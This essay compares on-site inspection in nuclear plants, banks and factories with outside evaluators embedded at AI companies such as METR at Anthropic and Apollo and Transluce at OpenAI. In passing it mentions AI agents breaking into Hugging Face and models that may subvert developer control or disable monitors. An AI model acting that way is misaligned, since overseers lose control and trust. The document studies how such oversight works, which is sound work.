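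The task force reviewed these events knowing about the hole, so its account may make the signs look clearer than they did in 1999. But the rust did exist, and a laboratory suggested at the time that it probably came from a small steam leak.

People could also have learned something about the plant's culture without knowing anything about corrosion. Between 1991 and 2001, the company cut its engineering staff from 218 to 123. For about a decade, it put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. In 2000, it moved the lid back to the reactor on schedule even though some managers knew the lid was not clean. GAO points out that the NRC's inspections did not directly assess safety culture. A visitor who had asked the engineers what work they kept postponing might have learned more about that culture than the resident inspectors did.

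Being on site did help at least once. In December 1998, the plant found a minor leak at a valve and planned to repair it without removing the insulation to check for corrosion. After an NRC inspector questioned this plan, workers removed the insulation and found a second leak around most of the valve's seal. But the inspection report's summary praised the company's performance without mentioning that the inspector had needed to prompt the check. Anyone who read only the summary would have thought better of the plant than the inspector's experience justified.

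Davis-Besse shows that years on site cannot make up for a lack of the right technical knowledge, but a single case is not enough to estimate how many problems resident inspectors catch at other plants.

### Examiners inside the banks

AI companies have cited resident bank supervision as a precedent for letting outsiders, such as METR's evaluators at Anthropic, work inside the companies. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the American central bank that oversees many of the largest banks, has long stationed examiners in those banks' offices. The examiners can attend meetings, ask for documents and get to know the people who make decisions.

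After the financial crisis, the New York Fed wanted to know why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. Beim (2014) recalls that its president, William Dudley, asked him in late spring 2009 to take on a study. David Beim was a professor at Columbia Business School and had already advised the New York Fed on its examinations.

Many people told Beim that supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had therefore been less aggressive in finding problems and following up on them. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that one supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," referring to "regulatory capture", in which regulators come to serve the interests of the companies they oversee. Senior officials asked Beim to take the remark out of his report, and he refused.

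The examiners were mild because they depended on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs and often believed that avoiding confrontation would help, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. This is a sensible way to get information, but the information is of little use if an examiner never presses the bank to change for fear of losing its cooperation.

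Beim also criticized how the New York Fed treated its own employees. Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's ‘intensely deferential' regulatory culture* quotes his view that those who spoke out were "frequently hammered down". An examiner could therefore be willing to challenge a bank but afraid to contradict a superior at the Fed.

More direct evidence comes from Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to the investment bank Goldman Sachs, who secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues. The Fed dismissed her in 2012. She said it did so because she would not change her finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. In one recording, after a meeting with Goldman about a deal that concerned the examiners, a colleague worried that sounding critical would discourage the bank from disclosing such things in the future. The New York Fed rejected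 the allegations about its supervision and said it based personnel decisions on performance.

Segarra chose what to record and was in a dispute with her employer, so the recordings alone cannot show how common such deference was. But they fit what Beim's interviewees had told him three years before her dismissal. Much like the consultants at Texas City, Beim was an outsider who found a serious problem mainly by interviewing people, and he had been invited by someone who wanted to hear about it.

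If capture can set in within three weeks, as the supervisor told Beim, moving examiners to a different bank every few years will not prevent it. Rotation may still stop it from getting worse.

### What happens when supervisors move away

If supervisors' closeness to banks did more harm than good, banks should become safer when their supervisors leave. Economists have tested this with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017), OCC staff work from more than 60 field offices around the country. The researchers collected the offices' locations from 1984 to 2014.

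*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* reports that after a regulator's office closed, the banks it had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place. All of this made them more likely to fail. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage found in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* that banks affected by closures also had larger loan losses and failed more often during the 2008–09 crisis.

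Supervision of savings and loan associations in one region almost disappeared in 1983, when a regional office of the Federal Home Loan Bank system moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 people in the office's supervision department refused to move, leaving two field agents to cover almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that the institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and became more likely to fail. The failures also cost more, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent institutions.

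Examiners stopped visiting banks in person during the COVID-19 pandemic. Shin's *The Effect of Off-Site Examination* uses this change to compare banks near a field office with banks far from one. The distant banks took more risk with their assets and prepared less cautiously for loan losses. Shin argues that visits give examiners information missing from a bank's figures.

These studies are good evidence that nearby supervisors restrain banks, despite any capture. But an examiner who drives over from a field office is in a different position from one with a desk in the bank. Beim wrote about some of the world's largest banks, where examiners may depend more on bank staff to explain complicated businesses. A field office might give most of the benefits of local knowledge with less risk of capture, though none of these researchers compared the two arrangements directly.

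The studies also measured how banks behaved, not how many problems supervisors found. Lim and colleagues think nearby supervisors made banks set money aside for losses sooner, restricted large cash payouts and gave useful advice. An evaluator without legal powers can give advice but cannot enforce it. Evaluators might still have some effect just by being there, as surveyors seem to in American hospitals.

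### Auditors who come back

Large brands send auditors to check working conditions in the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors recorded fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when they had less experience or training, when the team was all male, and when the supplier paid for the audit.

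In his summary of the research, Toffel (2015) specifies that the decline in violations found on a return visit occurs when the individual auditors have been there before. If the decline came only from factories correcting earlier violations, which would be good news, a new auditor should find fewer too. Jin and Lee found the same pattern among Florida's restaurant inspectors, but did not attribute it to friendship with the owners. Returning auditors may go easy on people they know, or they may stop looking in places where they found nothing last time.

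Auditors are therefore likely to find more violations if they have seen many factories, but fewer if they have already seen the one they are auditing. A company that wants thorough audits should send experienced people to places that are new to them. An inspector who spends years at one site gets to know it well but sees less of the variety that helps in recognizing what is unusual. The senior contractors at Texas City had seen that variety because they knew other plants in the area.

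### Access and capture together

To expose a problem, an outsider has to see some sign of it, recognize what the sign means and report it. A longer stay mainly helps with seeing. It may make recognition harder as the sign becomes familiar, and capture makes outsiders less willing to report. The table gives made-up probabilities for a technical problem whose signs appear only occasionally.

| Who does the work | Sees a sign | Recognizes it | Reports it | Overall chance |
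|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting specialist | 25% | 60% | 90% | 14% |
| Resident generalist | 95% | 40% | 70% | 27% |
| Resident collects, specialist judges and reports | 95% | 60% | 90% | 51% |

With these numbers, the resident is about twice as likely as the visitor to expose the problem. If the resident's chance of recognizing it fell from 40% to below about 20%, the visitor would be more likely to expose it. At Davis-Besse, the residents saw nearly everything, but their chance of recognizing the problem must have been very low.

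Dividing the work between a resident and outsiders is more effective than relying on either alone, provided that the resident reports what happened without first judging whether it matters. The NRC's regional staff, however, told GAO that they did not routinely pass on information they considered unimportant, and nobody on site thought the rust in the filters was important. A corrosion specialist at headquarters might have disagreed after reading the laboratory's analysis.

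## What outside evaluators have seen inside AI companies

Outside evaluators enter AI companies by invitation, whereas nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have a legal right to enter the organizations they supervise. Their agreement with each company determines what the evaluators may see, whom they may talk to and how much they may publish. Companies have granted more access since 2025, though OpenAI has so far given less than it promised.

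### From questionnaires to interviews

METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, began by asking for written answers. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. A questionnaire can provide information that a test cannot, such as how the company trained the model, but an evaluator with no other evidence has to trust the company's answers.

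That October, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of "sabotage", meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR thought this was much closer to the scrutiny it wanted, but admitted that its procedures would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review. An evaluator in that position can catch weak reasoning and honest mistakes, but probably not deliberate concealment.

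Anthropic again provided an unredacted report when METR (2026) reviewed its case about sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

By September 2026, METR had interviewed an Anthropic employee for a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. The employee belonged to a team that follows the subject. METR (2026) also used a questionnaire, the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, or standard tests, and a few tests of its own, which it ran over ten business days. It then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. One well-informed employee can explain a puzzling score, but a single interview reveals little about what the rest of the company thinks.

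### A staff survey that proved little

Companies also survey their own employees and cite the results as evidence of safety. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how staff used the model.

METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little information about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing of the questions was a problem. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

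Small samples are particularly bad at ruling things out. Suppose one researcher in ten believes a model can already do most of a colleague's job. A survey of 15 randomly chosen researchers would have a 21% chance (0.9^15) of including nobody who believes this, and the company could then truthfully report that nobody surveyed held that view.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but its own later tests suggested that the model could not automate R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore right, but a reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have missed that the report did not adequately support it.

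METR wrote a second review to match the changes it expected Anthropic to make to its report, but advised readers to use the first, which covered the report as Anthropic originally presented it. METR noted in the second review that the report depended substantially on evidence the public could not see, such as internal monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company.

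### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators far more access. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that every leading AI company take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company for weeks or months. They would have "employee-like access", meaning roughly the same internal tools, documents and colleagues as the company's own staff. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), they would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12.

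Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 for the point that a company's own procedures, safeguards and habits can matter as much to the risk as the model does. An evaluator with access only to the model cannot tell whether the company monitors all uses of it or what staff do when it behaves alarmingly.

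A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the promises "may not amount to much" if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if the companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

The companies also made a less demanding promise to the American government. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that they pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. An auditor can meet that description without anything like an employee's access.

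In the same update, dated October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

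EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. It also cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse illustrate her point about expertise, since they had plenty of access but no training in boric acid corrosion.

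### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most detailed findings so far come from an assessment that ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Anthropic announced the new access about nine weeks into the eleven-week assessment, so the findings mostly reflect the earlier, narrower terms.

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build the next one, a company may have less and less time to notice a problem before it has a more powerful model. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the fear that AI could eventually build more powerful AI without people, a stage known as recursive self-improvement.

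METR put substantial work into its assessment. Its staff on the project amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), or about 1,100 hours of work at 40 hours a week. That is at least twice what Keogh's teams probably spent at each English hospital trust, and about three quarters of the NRC's inspection time at Davis-Besse in 1999.

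METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's benchmark scores, headcount, staff use of AI, and the computing power it used for training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR reviewed staff surveys and scores for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not use the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

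METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that, on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade), Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without specifying that the estimate was for well-specified tasks. METR was unsure how far it applied to anything else.

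The main measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the earlier scores had understated Anthropic's progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

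METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

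The interviews helped explain these numbers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI, so an evaluator who spoke only to the first researcher could have got too simple an explanation.

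Employees' impressions of their own speed were less useful. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that the polls also measured individual speed rather than the company's overall rate of progress, since a researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour may still have to wait for a training run. Both numbers could be correct, but anyone who used the polls to estimate the overall rate would have been wrong by a factor of six.

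### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had a contractual right to redact non-public information from METR's text before publication, and it used this right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on missing evidence. It listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

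Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. That concern is reasonable here, because a detailed account of how one company had doubled its pace could help competitors do the same. But METR considered much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal.

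Members of the British Parliament have tried to see the evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on November 27. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on December 4 and refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

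Secrecy is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a second team could still check METR's work under the same confidentiality rules. The engineering colleges checked pollution audits in Gujarat in much the same way.

METR also examined Anthropic's August risk report, and its access revealed a difference between the public and private versions. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, according to Brinsa, put the central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

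The public statement was accurate, but it sounded more certain and reassuring than the private one. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

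### The pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR may choose its own priorities within that run.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo wants to know whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

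Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one OpenAI has not released, and read the reasoning the models write out before they answer. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

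The terms differ from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | 4 months | 6 weeks, starting in early December |
| Team | Equivalent of 2.5 full-time people | 6 people | Staff whom OpenAI must approve |
| Subject | Whether AI speeds up the company's research | Whether models subvert their developers' control | How well OpenAI's own tests detect bad behavior |
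| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, and special rules cover conversations with staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because a model can do harm long before its release. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will be able to see anything important that OpenAI's managers cut from the public version. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about access, and plans to publish a list of what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

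Apollo Research and OpenAI were in dispute by early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, thought the limits might prevent a definitive result.

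*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterization. OpenAI's November announcement had promised Apollo access to selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and "flagged behaviors" in the first of two stages. That sounds like more than one part of one model's training. The two sides may disagree about what belongs in the first stage, or OpenAI may have narrowed the work since November. Apollo has the right to describe the limits on its work, so its reports should make clear what it did not get.

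### Talking to OpenAI's employees

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

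This rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken, as someone apparently was about the death certificates at Burton. It may do little harm on technical questions. If a researcher tells Apollo that a model tried to disable a monitor, Apollo may be able to confirm it from the logs.

Findings about culture are much harder to establish without relying on what people say. Under Apollo's rule, nobody could have published that Boeing employees distrusted their reporting system, or that workers at Texas City were afraid, unless the company had attested to it or the visitors had found other proof. A company that disputed the finding would have had good reason to refuse to attest to it.

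OpenAI also limits whom Apollo can talk to. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all. She values these conversations because employees "tell you what you're missing".

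If 20 employees outside the approved list know about a serious problem, and each has a 10% chance of approaching an assessor in confidence, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If each has only a 1% chance of doing so knowing that the company would find out, that falls to 18%. The 10% and 1% are made up, but staff at the hospitals Keogh reviewed often came to his teams in private, and OpenAI's rule makes that much harder. OpenAI also dismissed colleagues of Apollo's potential informants that autumn, which is unlikely to have made private approaches easier.

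Von Arx also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. At a software company, the messaging system may be the closest thing to Goffman's back region. Access would probably become less useful once employees knew about it, because they could move delicate conversations elsewhere. But evaluators could still read old messages, which employees didn't write with evaluators in mind.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and there is a process for getting statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and had chosen the ones that mattered most to the safety claims being assessed.

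Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but he thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention that promise. Transluce is planning a broader assessment for early 2027. The details are not final, but the plan will show whether OpenAI is working toward employee-like access or has settled for less.

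### How independent the evaluators are

The harshest criticism of these arrangements came in September, before most of them had begun. Gyges, who writes an AI newsletter, argued that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove to be a meaningful check on the company.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. METR tells the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Because METR has no legal authority, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

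METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. In the Anthropic assessment, it used the free access mainly to analyze data. Gyges objects that free use is worth money too, although METR could hardly study a company's models without using them.

The criticism of METR's other funding is less direct. METR recently received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. That program got money from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR but concedes this is impossible to prove.

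METR's assessments since then answer part of the criticism, because an evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have written milder ones. METR said publicly that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence and that the company's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. In May, it had called the evidence in an earlier report inadequate.

But White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's main finding, and Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy on scaling up its models, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Amodei had been warning about the same trend since September. Publishing a damaging finding that Anthropic believed to be false would be a harder test of METR's independence.

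In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more honest when the plants no longer chose or paid them. METR and Transluce refuse payment, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and an organization that studies the most advanced AI needs access to continue its work. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Job offers can create another conflict. During the assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work, and METR disclosed what had happened. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". The job market for people who understand these systems is small, so such conflicts are likely to recur.

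Goodfire, one of the OpenAI assessors, may have a closer commercial relationship with the company than the others do. Goodfire studies how AI models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should not treat it as an independent audit.

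A government inspectorate would avoid some of these problems because it would not depend on a company's invitation. But inspectors with legal powers can still become deferential, as some of the New York Fed's examiners did toward banks.

### Models and culture

Nearly everything that evaluators have published from inside AI companies concerns the models, the speed of research or the technical safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents on site and found vulnerabilities, some of which OpenAI says it has fixed. METR's 15 or so interviews at Anthropic were about the pace of research, and METR does not claim to have measured whether employees cut corners under pressure or feel free to raise concerns. Apollo and Transluce are also studying models and tests, so a favorable report from either would be little evidence about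 those habits.

A few findings bear on culture. The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differ in ways that show how the company presented an uncomfortable estimate to outsiders. In the private version, its staff had written the uncertainty down, and they let METR read it, which people who wanted to conceal a problem would have avoided. This suggests the company is fairly candid internally and more guarded in public.

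The miscounted survey answer is weaker evidence, because careful organizations make clerical mistakes too. If METR kept finding mistakes and all of them made the company look safer, that would be stronger evidence.

METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, which could have revealed more. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. Computing power is expensive and researchers compete for it, so the division would have shown what the company gives up for safety, much as BP's budget cuts at Texas City did. The figures are commercially sensitive, which may be why Anthropic withdrew them.

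A refusal of this kind is only modest evidence of a problem. Suppose a company with a poor safety culture would refuse such a request 60% of the time, and a sound but secretive company would refuse 40% of the time. One refusal would then raise a 30% probability of a poor culture to about 39%. Transluce's planned list of accepted and refused requests could be more informative because it could reveal a pattern. If a company shares sensitive technical details but withholds records of its own decisions, its refusals are harder to explain by ordinary secrecy.

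Apollo may also learn something about OpenAI's culture from the "flagged behaviors" it was promised. By tracing a few of these warnings from the first alert to the final decision, the assessors could see whether anyone followed up and how OpenAI treats bad news, which Westrum considers the best clue to the rest of a culture. The records would let them establish their finding without OpenAI's attestation.

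## How much weight visits and interviews should carry in judging an AI company

An evaluator who spends weeks inside an AI company will form an opinion of its safety culture, even if the job was only to test a model. Readers of the evaluator's report must decide how much to rely on that opinion. Existing schemes for judging AI companies treat this kind of evidence very differently, and one of them uses no visits.

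### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check AI companies' safety claims at one of four "AI Assurance Levels". The level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Higher levels require more time and access, and depend less on trusting the company.

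| Level | Length | Whom the auditors interview | What the auditors take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | Most of what the company tells them |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | Staff in safety, security, policy and product, about how they really make decisions | That the areas they sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them |
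| 3, high | Several years | Anyone relevant | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Staff, at short notice | Very little, even if the company is determined to cheat |

An audit at the first level cannot detect a gap between a company's documents and its practice, so it provides almost no evidence about safety culture. At the second level, auditors compare what staff tell them with release checklists and records of decisions, and can find carelessness in the areas they examine. Only the third level includes a formal assessment of safety culture, and auditors at that level can also read internal messages about safety as staff write them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. By their criteria, METR's eleven weeks and about 15 interviews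 at Anthropic probably fall between the first two levels.

Interviews still have a use at the lower levels. Brundage and colleagues write that if interviews reveal a culture of cutting corners, this may be a clue to gaps in the technical safeguards. Knowing who wrote a document and what that person stood to gain also helps an auditor judge how far to believe it. Both uses are modest, since the auditor still has to check the safeguard or the document.

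The levels are a proposal, and nobody has measured how many problems an audit at each level would miss. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more, but a buyer can't tell how much the extra money would reduce the miss rate. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could get more work if companies adopted the scheme.

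### Claims that an evaluator can test

Apollo Research bases its principles for embedded evaluations on verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that any developer should be able to make. These match the four questions Apollo is studying at OpenAI. One of the claims is that the models never tried to subvert the developer's control during internal use.

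An evaluator knows that a single confirmed attempt in the company's logs would refute such a claim. "We have a strong safety culture" is much harder to refute, because a company can dismiss any bad example as an exception.

Evaluators can also turn parts of a safety culture into testable claims. Suppose a company states that a person reviews every serious warning from its monitoring system within a day, and an evaluator checks 50 of these warnings at random. If staff had missed the deadline for 5% of all serious warnings, the evaluator would have a 92% chance of finding at least one missed deadline. The result would also be easier to verify than an impression that people seem conscientious, because a second evaluator could repeat the test.

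The drawback is that a company may claim only what it thinks it can prove. A list that applies to every developer, like Apollo Research's, reduces this problem, but Apollo's list concerns how models behave. Apollo's proposal for "training-run assessments" is more relevant to culture, because outsiders would examine how a company trained a model, including how its staff responded to warning signs. A company could pass the technical parts of such an assessment and do badly on the part about staff responses.

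### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies without visiting them. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, its staff collected public material on nine companies up to June 3 and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then used 37 indicators to grade each company in six areas. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

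One of the index's indicators covers a company's reporting culture and its record with whistleblowers, separately from the quality of its written policy. The reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The index also concludes that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct, and calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

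Outside graders can assess companies that let nobody in, but they can use only public information and what a company chooses to put in a survey. The Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July index in June, the month before OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

For its index, the Future of Life Institute averages the grades of seven experts and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the experts agreed. The difference between a C+ and a C may be smaller than their disagreement. A company can also improve its score on one indicator just by answering the survey. The index is most useful for identifying large differences, such as whether a company has published a safety framework at all.

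### Fifteen interviews at an invented company

Suppose that an AI company lets an evaluator interview 15 employees. Before the visit, outsiders think there is a 30% chance that the company has a serious safety problem. If it does, 10% of the staff know about it. If it does not, there is a 10% chance that the evaluator will raise a false alarm. The interview formula and Bayes' rule then give these results:

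| Chance that an employee who knows speaks up | Chance that the evaluator detects the problem | Probability of a problem after a clean visit | Probability of a problem after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 29% | 37% |
| 30% | 37% | 23% | 61% |
| 60% | 60% | 16% | 72% |

If staff are afraid, a clean visit lowers the probability of a serious problem only from 30% to 29%. If staff are unusually frank, it roughly halves the probability, which is still about one in six. No row would justify a headline that the company is safe.

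The table uses a 10% false alarm rate in every row, but frightened employees probably make fewer mistaken complaints as well as fewer accurate ones. If the false alarm rate in the first row were 3%, an alarm would raise the probability to about 67% instead of 37%. An evaluator who hears a serious complaint at a company where hardly anyone talks should therefore take it more seriously than the table suggests.

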